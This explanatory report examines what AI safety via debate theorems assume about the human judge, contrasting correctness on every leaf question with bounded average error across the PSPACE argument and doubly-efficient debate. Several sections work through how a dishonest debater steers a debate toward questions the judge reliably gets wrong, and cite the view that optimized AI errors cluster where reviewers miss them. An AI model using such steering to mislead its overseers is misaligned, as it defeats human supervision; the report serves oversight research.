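# What debate theorems assume about the judge: correctness on every question or a bounded average error

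## What does a debate theorem promise, and where does the judge enter it?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and compared it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell which of two moves is stronger, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game. Their hope for debate rested on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they left it to experiments to determine where that claim is true.

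Since then, theorists have proved that honesty is a winning strategy under stated conditions. Their theorems cover the game and its rules, not whether training produces systems that play it well. One of the conditions is always about the judge, and it is easy to overlook because it is often part of a definition.

### A dispute that shrinks to one line

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code. A second system reviews it and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the code by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The first system points to the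 library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The dispute now depends on the version number, which a human judge can look up quickly without understanding, or even reading, the rest of the pull request.

The two AI systems are the *debaters*. The *honest debater* follows the strategy that the protocol (the rules of the debate) prescribes for the side that is right. The *judge* is the limited human whose answers settle the debate, or a stand-in, such as a model that imitates human verdicts. The *top-level question*, written x, is "Is this pull request correct?" in this example. In the *decomposition*, the debaters split the claim about x into sub-claims, then split one of those, and so on, until they reach a *leaf question*, which is small enough for the judge to answer directly. Here the leaf question is which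 version of the library runs in production.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the decomposition as a tree in which every node is a yes-or-no question. A simple rule, which all parties accept before the debate starts, turns the answers to a node's q sub-questions into an answer for the node, such as "yes if all of them are yes" or "yes if most of them are yes". The questions left after d rounds of splitting are the leaves, and the judge settles each leaf with one answer. Checking the whole tree would require asking the judge q^d questions. With ten sub-questions at each split and four rounds, that makes 10,000 leaf questions, and a single debate reaches one of them.

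This saving is what makes debate attractive, and it is also why the judge's errors matter so much. Suppose the judge would answer 100 of the 10,000 leaf questions wrongly. A leaf chosen at random would be one of those 100 only 1 percent of the time. But if the rules let a dishonest debater influence which sub-claim comes next, and that debater knows where the judge goes wrong, the debate may end at one of them every time, and so always reach the wrong result, even though the judge is right on 99 percent of the leaves.

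### Human judgement as a black box

In the mathematics, human judgement is represented by an *oracle*, a function O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} that takes a question, written as a string of n bits, and returns yes or no in a single step. Anyone in the model may query the oracle, but nobody may look inside it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also lets the oracle represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings, and allows a random version that draws a yes or no independently for each query.

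Debate uses two debaters because it treats human judgement as a black box. Since the 1990s, complexity theory has shown how a weak checker can verify the claims of a single strong but untrusted prover. These results need a mathematically precise description of the computation under dispute, which nobody has for human judgement. The best-known of them are false once the computation can consult a black box, or oracle. Irving and his co-authors found in 2018 that adding a second, competing prover restores the checker's power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) returns to a single prover, but requires extra structure in either the computation or the oracle.

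In these models, both the debaters and the judge can consult the oracle. A debater's query represents the AI system using its training to predict what a human would answer. A query from the judge's side represents a person actually answering a question, and only these queries count towards the human time a debate requires. A debater who can predict every human answer can also predict the human's mistakes, so the model already includes the risk that a debater will steer towards bad leaves.

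A debate theorem makes two guarantees. Suppose debater A claims that the answer to x is yes and debater B disputes it. *Completeness* means that if the answer is yes, an honest A obtains the verdict "yes" with probability at least c, whatever B does. *Soundness* means that if the answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most s, whatever A does. In the 2023 definition, c is above one half and s is below it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the ideal values c = 1 and s = 0 with an oracle that never varies. With a random oracle they reach 3/5 and 2/5, and running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

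The guarantee also limits how much work the judge and the honest debater must do. Asking the judge all 10,000 leaf questions would give the same verdict without a debate, so a theorem is only interesting if the judge answers few questions. The honest debater must also be able to win with a realistic amount of computation. Otherwise, honesty would be the best strategy in theory, but no system that training could produce would be able to use it.

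### Three places for "every" and "average"

Theorists can state these guarantees in a strong form, with "for every", or in a weaker form. They make this choice separately for the top-level questions, the opponent's strategies and the judge's answers, and a strong form for one does not imply a strong form for another.

A debate theorem's guarantee may hold for every top-level question x, or only on average over questions drawn from some distribution μ. The soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate, the protocol of the 2025 paper, holds only on average. It limits a dishonest debater's expected payoff when x is drawn from μ. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for each individual question under their own protocol. An average guarantee may be enough for a developer who trains on a million questions and can tolerate a few thousand bad answers. It is much less reassuring to someone with one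 important question, because the failures could fall on exactly the questions that matter.

The claim "for every dishonest strategy there is an honest reply that wins" is much weaker than "there is an honest strategy that wins against every dishonest one". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move has a reply that beats it, but no single move beats all the others. Game theorists connect the weaker form with a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. An honest strategy that is best whatever the opponent does is a *dominant strategy*. The soundness half of prover-estimator debate has the weaker form because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the honest reply by playing the dishonest debater repeatedly against itself, which they can do only once its strategy is fixed. Li and colleagues obtain a dominant strategy, and argue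 that training is more stable when one exists. Guarantees also differ in which opponents they cover. Some hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power, others only against one with resources comparable to the honest side's.

The remaining question is how accurate the judge's answers to leaf questions must be. A theorem may need the judge to be right on every leaf question a debater could steer towards, which this report calls *every-question correctness*. Or it may need only a small *average error*, the share of leaf questions, drawn from a stated distribution, that the judge gets wrong. Theorems usually assume every-question correctness, though seldom as a listed assumption. In the tree of Li and colleagues, the correct answer at a leaf is by definition the oracle's answer. Prover-estimator debate likewise takes the oracle as ground truth at the bottom of the decomposition.

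The guarantee holds on average over questions, but it does not cover a judge who is right only on average. Suppose μ is a stream of a million pull requests. The average is over which pull request comes up for debate, and the oracle stays the same throughout. Every debate still ends in a leaf question, and the proof assumes that the oracle answers it correctly.

### Four ways to model a fallible judge

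Much depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes when asked the same question again. *Fresh noise* is error that arises anew each time the judge is asked, and *persistent error* is a mistake the judge makes every time.

- **Fresh noise:** a tired engineer misreads a version number one time in ten, by accident. Ask her five times, and the majority of her answers is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.
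- **Persistent error:** an engineer believes that the documentation always describes the installed version. Ask him five times, and he gives the same wrong answer five times.

Asking several people instead of one can turn a persistent error into something like random error, provided that their mistakes differ. Chen and colleagues suggest this remedy, along with rephrasing the question. It doesn't correct a misconception that most of the panel shares. Repeating the whole debate has the same limit, because the majority verdict is wrong if every repetition leads to a leaf where the judge is reliably wrong. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out over training, and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that exploit human biases.

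The literature uses or suggests four models of the judge. The table orders them by how much error they allow. In the table, R(z) is the right answer to a leaf question z.

| Model | What must hold | Does asking again help? |
|---|---|---|
| No error | O(z) = R(z) for every z | There is nothing to correct |
| Small chance of error on every question | For each z, the probability that O(z) ≠ R(z) is at most ε | Only if the error is fresh |
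| Bounded share of wrong answers in unknown places | O(z) ≠ R(z) for at most a share ε of the questions | No |
| Independent random errors | Each asking of z goes wrong with probability below one half, independently of all others | Yes |

The model without error needs little comment. Applied to the leaf questions within a debater's reach, it is every-question correctness.

A small chance of error on every question can be modelled as a large pool of judges in which at most one in a hundred would get any given question wrong. The debaters settle on a leaf question, and a judge drawn at random from the pool then answers it. Because the one-in-a-hundred limit applies to every leaf, the judge's fallibility adds at most one percentage point to the probability of a wrong verdict, whichever leaf the debaters choose. If the protocol asks k leaf questions, it adds at most k points. The model is still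 demanding. It rules out any question that most people get wrong, and the calculation no longer holds if the debaters know beforehand which judge they will face and can look for questions that person would get wrong.

A judge who gets a bounded share of answers wrong is closer to how people usually think of a good but fallible expert. The judge may always get certain questions wrong, as long as there are few of them, and nobody has to know which they are. But a debater can then gain by steering the debate toward those questions, as with the 100 bad leaves. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether debate can verify anything if the oracle errs on an arbitrary subset of limited size. One approach is to require that the computation itself tolerate some errors. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε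 of the oracle's answers are changed. They use this property to catch a lying prover. If the prover has misreported more than a share ε of the answers, a random spot check of roughly 1/ε of them will probably find a false one. Otherwise, the lies cannot affect the output. If the wrong answers are human mistakes instead of a prover's lies, the same definition describes a procedure that tolerates a bounded share of judge error. A later section takes up the difficult matter of which questions that share should be measured over.

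The independent-error model allows the judge the most errors. A judge who is wrong a third of the time on every question still qualifies, because the majority answer over 101 repetitions is wrong less than once in a thousand. The random oracle of the 2023 paper has the independence that this model needs. However, a single false belief that persists when the question is repeated disqualifies a judge here, even though the same judge could easily satisfy the bounded-share model. The rows of the table are therefore not ordered by realism, and a proof for one row does not automatically cover the rows above it.

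### Fidelity to a procedure, and truth

All four models compare the judge's answer with a right answer R(z), but most debate theorems contain no R. They define the right answer to x as whatever a long procedure M would output if somebody ran it in full, with a human H answering every question it raises. Theorists prove that debate gives this output, M(H), with a small fraction of the work.

In a later post from the UK AI Security Institute, Irving sets out the two assumptions behind this: running M in full would give a safe answer, and running it in full is impractical. Some protocol therefore has to skip steps, and the theorems are about that skipping. No theorem about debate establishes that M(H) is safe, which is a claim about people and the design of M. For the claim to hold, M has to query H often enough to correct for noise in H's answers, and has to reach its answer through other questions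 where H is systematically wrong. Irving considers this a demanding requirement.

An example from the 2023 paper shows the gap. A researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, debater A states a probability of 3/4 that a human would see such a flaw. Debater B objects, and the question goes to human raters. A wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The protocol's designers proved that it reproduces human opinion accurately, and it does so here without anyone establishing whether the study is flawed.

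How much this matters depends on the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their 2023 model with the drafting of laws and contracts, where they take correctness to be "defined by human judgement". That view is reasonable for a contract, since in the worst case a court decides what it means, but much less so for a question about a version number or whether a drug works.

Buhl and colleagues separate the two matters more carefully than the theoretical papers do. They sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe in a particular setting. Their M builds every possible breakdown of a claim, follows each to its full depth and calls a simulated human judge at every leaf. They want a proof that the trained system's outputs match those of M up to small perturbations. They also need to show that M's outputs are mostly true even when slightly perturbed, and for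 this they look partly to experiments, such as trial debates in mathematics, where one can compare human verdicts with known answers. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

They also describe a failure that better judges would not fix. A debater might use a term in different senses in different sub-claims. Suppose that "tested" means "has passed some test" in one branch of the pull-request debate and "has passed every test" in another. A judge who sees only the leaves could answer every leaf question correctly, and the conclusion could still be false. The decomposition has to be valid too, and checking that also takes human judgement.

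The oracle O in a debate theorem can therefore be read in two ways. If O stands for whatever the human says, the judge cannot be wrong, because the model has no separate truth to compare the judge's answers with, and the theorem guarantees only fidelity to M(H). If O stands for the truth, the theorem guarantees true answers, but only if the judge agrees with O on every leaf question the debaters could raise. Switching between these readings only changes which human judgments must be assumed reliable. For the pull request, the developer has to assume either that engineers who checked everything would reach the right verdict, or that the engineer who checks the version number gets it right.

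## What kind of judge does the original PSPACE argument need?

The first debate theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program. Irving and colleagues called this program H. It reads a finished debate, runs for a modest length of time and returns true or false. With H as the judge, two perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that goes far beyond what H could work out alone. H never makes a mistake, so the proof doesn't cover a judge who does. A short calculation can cover that case, and the result depends on whether the judge makes new mistakes each time or repeats the same ones.

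### Little memory, unlimited time

Complexity theorists sort questions by the resources a program needs to answer them. *P* contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows like some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. *NP* contains the questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. In Sudoku, for example, checking a filled-in grid takes much less work than finding it. *PSPACE* contains the questions that a program can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

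A program can find out which player wins a game of Go with a capped number of turns by trying every line of play and reusing the same memory for each one. It would run for longer than the age of the universe but would need little storage. A program can likewise count the primes below some huge limit by testing one number after another and storing only the running total.

Every PSPACE question can take the form of a *quantified formula*, a statement about true/false variables in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. A small example is

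∃x ∀y ∃z [(x or y) and (z ≠ y)].

The formula means that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes the bracket true. It can also be read as a game in which debater A picks x, debater B picks y, A picks z, and A wins if the bracket is true. A can always win by setting x to true and then making z the opposite of whatever B chose, so the formula is true. The order of moves matters because, if A had to pick z before B picked y, B could always win by copying z.

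Irving and colleagues use such formulas to compare ways of training AI. If the judge answers questions alone, as in supervised learning, the method covers the questions in P. If one AI system supplies evidence for the judge to check, it covers those in NP. Adding an opponent who replies gives formulas with two quantifiers, and each further turn adds another. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

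### The proof

The first step, which Irving and colleagues take from a textbook theorem, turns an arbitrary PSPACE computation into a game. A program with s bits of memory has at most 2^s possible memory states, so it either stops within 2^s steps or loops forever. Suppose A claims that the program answers "yes" within that time. A states what the memory contains halfway through, and B chooses which half to dispute. A then gives the midpoint of that half, B chooses again, and after s rounds the dispute covers a single step, which the judge can check. "There is a midpoint such that, for both halves, the claim holds" is a quantified formula, and repeating the split gives the alternating pattern of quantifiers.

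The second step shows that the side that is right can always win. The game is a tree whose branches are the debaters' choices. Each leaf is a complete set of choices, and H determines who wins there. We can then work out the winner at every other position, starting from the leaves. If A moves next, the position is a win for A if at least one of the next positions is, and if B moves next, it is a win for A only if all of them are. The formula is true exactly when the top position is a win for A. The debater who wins from the top position can always move to another position that is a win for them, and every move the opponent can make also leads to such a position. Honest play therefore ends at a leaf that H awards to the honest debater, whatever the opponent does.

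The judge evaluates only that leaf. With 40 variables, the tree has 2^40 leaves, about 1.1 trillion.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge evaluates every leaf correctly. The debaters need this power because finding the right move means knowing the labels, which can require working through the whole tree. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues criticize the original framework because its honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. With less computing power, debaters may also face obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find. The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues describes its judges as "limited but free of error" and lists this among the simplifications that later theory should remove. Irving and colleagues also present the whole result as an analogy and don't expect practical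 machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### One wrong leaf in a trillion

The derivations in this part and the next, including their numerical examples, are this report's own.

The 2018 paper gives a protocol for counting primes. Debater A states how many primes are in some range and how many are in each half. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and debater B points to it. A splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left. The judge checks that the counts add up at each split and whether the last number is prime.

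Suppose the range holds 2^40 numbers, so the debate takes 40 splits, and N of the numbers are prime. The judge is right about every number in the range except 91, which she always takes for a prime even though it is 7 times 13. A dishonest A claims there are N + 1 primes. At each split, A gives the correct count for the half without 91 and adds one to the count for the half with it, so the two counts always add up to A's previous claim. B can only dispute the half that contains 91, because A's other count is correct and A could defend it. After 40 splits the debate arrives at 91. A says it is prime, B says it isn't, and the judge sides with A.

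The same mistake defeats an honest A who claims N. At every split, B disputes the half containing 91, although A's count for it is correct, and the debate again ends at 91. A says that 91 is not prime, and the judge disagrees. One persistent error in about 1.1 trillion leaves therefore breaks both completeness and soundness. The game still gives a definite answer, N + 1, which is the count of numbers in the range that this judge considers prime, including 91.

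This protocol gives a dishonest debater unusual freedom, since they can place the lie under any leaf. In a formula game each debater sets only half of the variables, so the honest debater's moves keep the other from reaching most leaves. Even so, a single judge error can be enough to reverse the outcome. Suppose that in each of 20 rounds A picks a bit and B answers with a bit, and B wins only by matching A's bit every time. B can always do this, so A's claim to have a winning strategy is false. Now suppose the judge misreads one of the 2^40 leaves, the one where both players have chosen a particular sequence S, and sees a mismatch that isn't there. A can now guarantee a win by playing S. If B copies it, the judge wrongly awards the game to A, and if B departs from it anywhere, A wins under the rules.

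Copying leads to 2^20 possible endings, one for each sequence that A might play. Errors on other leaves do no harm to a B who keeps copying. If the judge's persistent errors fall at random across the tree, a share of one in a million puts about one of them among these endings. At one in 100,000 there are about ten, and the chance that A finds none is below 0.01 percent. B could then be saved only by an error in the other direction, a wrong copy that the judge takes for an exact one, and winning that way would no longer be honest play. The tolerable share shrinks as the tree gets deeper:

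| Variables in the copying game | Leaves in the tree | Endings when B copies | Persistent-error share that puts about one error among them | B's chance of winning with 1 percent fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | At least 99% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | At least 99% |
| 60 | 1.2 quintillion | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | At least 99% |

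Some games are less fragile than this. If the honest debater has several winning moves at some point and knows where the judge errs, it can choose a move that avoids those errors. But a general guarantee also has to cover games in which only one move wins.

### Why fresh noise costs so little

The last column of the table follows from the proof. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability at most p at every leaf, and the noise is fresh, so the debaters cannot predict the judge's errors. If the honest debater follows the winning strategy from the proof, the debate ends at a leaf where the correct verdict is for the honest side, whatever the opponent does. The judge errs there with probability at most p, so the honest debater wins with probability at least 1 − p. The same bound holds if the opponent moves at random, because the probability of error is then an average over such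 leaves, and it is at most p at each one.

This argument does not depend on the number of rounds, because the judge gives only one verdict per debate. The judge's noise does no more harm in a debate with 60 variables than in one with 20. The dishonest side wins with probability at most p, so the margin between honest and dishonest play is at least 1 − 2p. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time on every leaf, the margin is 80 percentage points.

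In both calculations, the honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus the largest p(ℓ) among the leaves that the opponent can reach. With uniform noise of 1 percent, that largest value is 1 percent, so the guaranteed chance is 99 percent. In the copying game with one misread leaf, the average of p(ℓ) over the tree is less than one in a trillion, but the largest value is 1, so the guaranteed chance is 0. The PSPACE theorem therefore still holds when the judge has a small chance of error on each question, but fails when there is a small share of questions that the judge always gets wrong.

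Two conditions limit the argument's tolerance for noise. First, the bound weakens when a protocol asks the judge for more than one verdict. The prime-counting debate asks for 40 additions and one primality test, and if each can go wrong with probability p, the bound becomes 1 − 41p. Handing the additions to a computer restores it to 1 − p. Second, the noise must be in the judge's verdict, not in the process under debate. Irving and colleagues point out that their protocol for checking a long simulation by repeated halving works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes that favor it. For example, it could claim that a thousand fair coins all landed heads, and no single toss would look suspicious.

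The value of p may be large, because a leaf in the PSPACE game is a whole transcript, and a person working through a long one has many chances to slip. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of the debate the judge needs to read. Like the 2018 proof, it allows the debaters unlimited power. It shows that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything in PSPACE (and slightly more, since the judge may use a fixed table of advice for each question length). If a circuit of m logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(m) + 3 bits are enough, because one debater writes out the computation and the other points to a single faulty step, a technique called cross-examination. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits, so a judge who misreads one bit in a thousand would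 reach a wrong verdict at most 2.3 percent of the time. If the same judge evaluated the whole circuit by hand, with one slip per thousand gates, they would make about a thousand slips.

Having the judge read less does not help with persistent error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require completeness and soundness on every input, meaning that the honest side must always be able to force the right verdict. A judge who always misjudges one kind of step violates that condition whenever a false step of that kind can change the result.

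### How the 2018 paper treats human judges

Irving and colleagues discuss human error, although the theorem leaves it out. Their first worry is *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion matches what one already believes. A debate follows a single path, so it may rely on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. They infer from the PSPACE result that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

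The proposed remedies include majority votes among several judges, extra weight for people who judge well, and better instructions and training. If 40 percent of people would get a leaf question wrong, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of 101 is wrong only about 2 percent of the time, but if 60 percent would get it wrong, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. For voting to help, most people must therefore be right on every leaf that a debater can reach. Another proposal is to find out which questions people judge badly and avoid relying on debate for those. That would deal with persistent errors, but only on questions known to produce them.

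A second worry is that the judge may not understand what the debaters are talking about. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Debater A says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and the dispute narrows to one inference. Both debaters accept three statements about "free functors" and "left adjoints", but A rejects a fourth that is supposed to follow from them. Someone with basic mathematical training might see that it does follow without knowing what a functor is. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. They would accept a debate that ends in an admission of ignorance, writing that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

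"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which gives some idea of what happens when the judge is often wrong. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4 percent accuracy. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. The network always gives the same answer for the same pixels, so its errors were persistent, and they were far more frequent than one in a trillion.

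The honest player did well here because it could avoid pixel combinations that the judge would misread, an advantage that the theorem does not use. Both players chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations with full access to the judge. The liar's wins still show the effect of steering the judge toward its errors. On random pixels the judge's confusions had no obvious pattern, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules were partly responsible, because players could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player therefore could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

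*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same kind of clustering well beyond toy games, in AI systems that carry out safety research. It argues that optimization will leave these systems' mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. A reviewer's average record on ordinary research would then be a poor guide to how many of those mistakes the reviewer will miss.

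### Can a leaf question be too hard for any judge?

When Irving and colleagues announced the method in 2018, they conceded that people might judge badly even after the debaters had narrowed a dispute to the simplest facts. A later blog post, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, developed the objection with a thought experiment in which a time traveller tries to convince a judge in 1800 that he has played the video game Fortnite that day. The judge knows nothing of electricity, computers or the internet, and an opponent who knows as much as the traveller denies everything. The post argued that some concepts may not break down into parts that such a judge could verify in a reasonable time, and that others may be beyond human understanding.

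The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the judge doesn't need to understand the whole explanation, only the leaf question that the debate reaches. For example, the leaf question might be whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other apart, which a person from 1800 can test. Shah does require the judge to be above a "universality threshold", meaning that the judge could in principle reach the answer given unlimited time. The post's author accepted this and withdrew most of the original criticism. They agreed that debate depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

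Shah's reply is a good answer to the claim that hard concepts put debate out of reach, because it shows how there could be a tree whose leaves an ignorant judge can evaluate. The theorem also requires correct verdicts on the leaves that a dishonest debater would choose. In an example from the post, current physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it, but the dishonest one argues within the accepted theory and sounds more plausible. Shah persuaded the post's author that the honest debater can start by exposing inconsistencies in the old physics before explaining the new. That works if at least one of those inconsistencies leads to an observation that the judge will accept against her own beliefs. If she dismisses each of them as a faulty measurement, the error is persistent, and a panel of physicists trained in the same theory may well share it.

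*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier, which makes good judges better and could make biased judges worse. It repeats the idea of a threshold, but warns that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. It also reports an informal trial in which experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge. The judge picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't know about it. In the next trial, the organizers let a judge ask questions during the debate. The PSPACE proof doesn't need this step because its debaters know exactly how the judge will respond to every possible transcript.

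## Does doubly-efficient debate tolerate human error by treating judgement as random?

The debaters in the PSPACE proof may have to work through a tree with a trillion leaves. In a 2023 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation. If a procedure M takes T steps to answer a question, the honest debater must be able to win in roughly T log T steps, only a little more than M itself takes. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. This is called *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

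The trade-off is that a person with enough time must be able to check every one of M's T steps, and Li and colleagues describe the resulting class of problems as more limited. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the same model, gives an example of what may fall outside this class. A language model may have learned a quick rule of thumb, while a version that a person could check would be as long as the language model's whole training data.

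The 2023 paper also lets the judge's answers vary at random, and in their slides Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noisy human judgement first among the problems they set out to solve. Their theorem tolerates human error that is small on every question, but it doesn't protect against a few questions that people reliably get wrong.

### The judge checks one step

The simplest protocol assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A claims that M outputs "yes" on x, and debater B denies it.

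1. A writes out the whole transcript of M's run. Wherever M puts a question to a human, A fills in the answer that a human would give.
2. B names one step that A got wrong, either because it breaks M's instructions or because a human would have answered differently.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a human at most one question. If the step is right, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

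If M outputs "yes", A can write the true transcript, and every step B could name will pass. If M outputs "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. B can run M to find such a step and name it. The honest side therefore always wins, and neither side needs to do much more than run M once.

This protocol uses *cross-examination*, which lets the parties question independent copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. For a language model, this only means running it again without the earlier messages. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020 for debaters with unlimited power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used it in 2026 to limit what the judge reads. Without it, the debaters can repeatedly halve the computation, as in the PSPACE proof, but the judge must then check about 20 complete memory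 states for a million-step procedure.

Suppose the judge consistently answers some question z wrongly. Both debaters can predict this, so A's honest transcript contains the wrong answer, and the debate returns M(H) with the judge's mistakes included. The harm depends on the design of M. One wrong answer can reverse the result if M outputs "yes" only when all of 10,000 answers are "yes", but 100 wrong answers will seldom matter if M takes a majority of the 10,000.

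### A protocol for people who disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by asking a randomly chosen person for each judgement. The probability of a "yes" is then the share of people who would say yes. This makes M a random procedure too. The right answer to x is "yes" if M outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it does so less than one third of the time.

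A can no longer write down *the* transcript, because M may run differently each time. A dishonest debater could also present an extremely lucky run, such as the thousand coins that all landed heads. In the stochastic protocol, both debaters therefore contribute to every random choice. The protocol first sets a precision parameter d, which is 150K rounded up, where K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

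1. A states a probability p̂ that the next bit of the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is a question to a human, p̂ is the share of people who would say yes.
2. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither side can fix the outcome alone.
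3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. B either accepts the round or disputes p̂. A dispute ends the debate.

When B disputes a human answer, the judge's side collects r = 192 d² ln 100 fresh answers to that question. B wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and A wins otherwise. If B never disputes a round, the last bit of the transcript is the verdict.

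Human raters answer these questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but developers accept A's output unless B objects. The judge's mistakes then matter because they affected what the two debaters learned during training.

### How sensitive may the procedure be?

A dishonest debater can shade every p̂ slightly and stay within the tolerance. Over a million rounds, these small misstatements could add up to a wrong verdict. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, which limits how much small changes in people's answers can change M's output. In symbols:

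sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here O is the actual population of judges, O′ is any other population, and M^O is M with its questions answered by O. "Sup" means the least upper bound, which is roughly the largest value. The left-hand side is the largest change, over all inputs x, in M's chance of outputting "yes" when O′ replaces O. The right-hand side is K times the largest difference between the two populations on any single question z.

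Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two statistics about a population, the mean of its yes-or-no answers and their XOR, which is 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose 100 people would all say no, but each answer has a 1 percent chance of coming out as a "yes". The expected share of "yes" answers rises from 0 to 1 percent, while the chance that their number is odd rises from 0 to 43 percent. K is about 1 for the mean and about 100 for the XOR. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for the XOR of fuzzy judgements, since a single error reverses it.

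The paper's motivating example, training a model to draft contracts in which every passage is correct, is closer to the XOR than to the mean. The paper mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose M approves a contract only if a reader approves each of its 1,000 passages, so K is about 1,000. If readers wrongly reject a sound passage 0.1 percent of the time, a flawless contract passes only 37 percent of the time.

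A better M would show each passage to 101 readers and require a majority for every passage. If 90 percent of people judge each passage correctly, K falls below 4. This M takes 101 times as many steps, but in a debate only the debaters have to run it.

Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper covers any problem that a K-Lipschitz procedure decides in T steps. If the right answer is "yes", an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. If it is "no", an honest B holds A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Every T-step procedure is K-Lipschitz for some K of about T, but the number of human answers grows with K², so the protocol saves human work on long procedures only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

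The two fractions come from the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. An honest B estimates each probability itself and disputes any p̂ that differs from its estimate by 1/(2d) or more. If A is off by 3/(4d) or more, B almost certainly disputes the round and wins. Any undisputed misstatements are therefore smaller than 1/d. A's stated probabilities can then be treated as the true answers of an imaginary population O′ that differs from the real one by less than 1/d on every question, and the undisputed transcript as a genuine run of M with O′.

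The Lipschitz condition then limits the change in M's chance of outputting "yes" to less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. When the right answer is "no", that chance starts below 1/3. Adding 1/150 for misstatements and 1/25 + 1/50 for bad luck in sampling raises that bound to exactly 2/5. When the right answer is "yes", a similar calculation gives about 0.63, which is above 3/5. These guarantees still allow a wrong verdict up to 40 percent of the time, and reducing that to 1 percent takes a majority vote over about 130 debates.

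### Twenty million answers to one question

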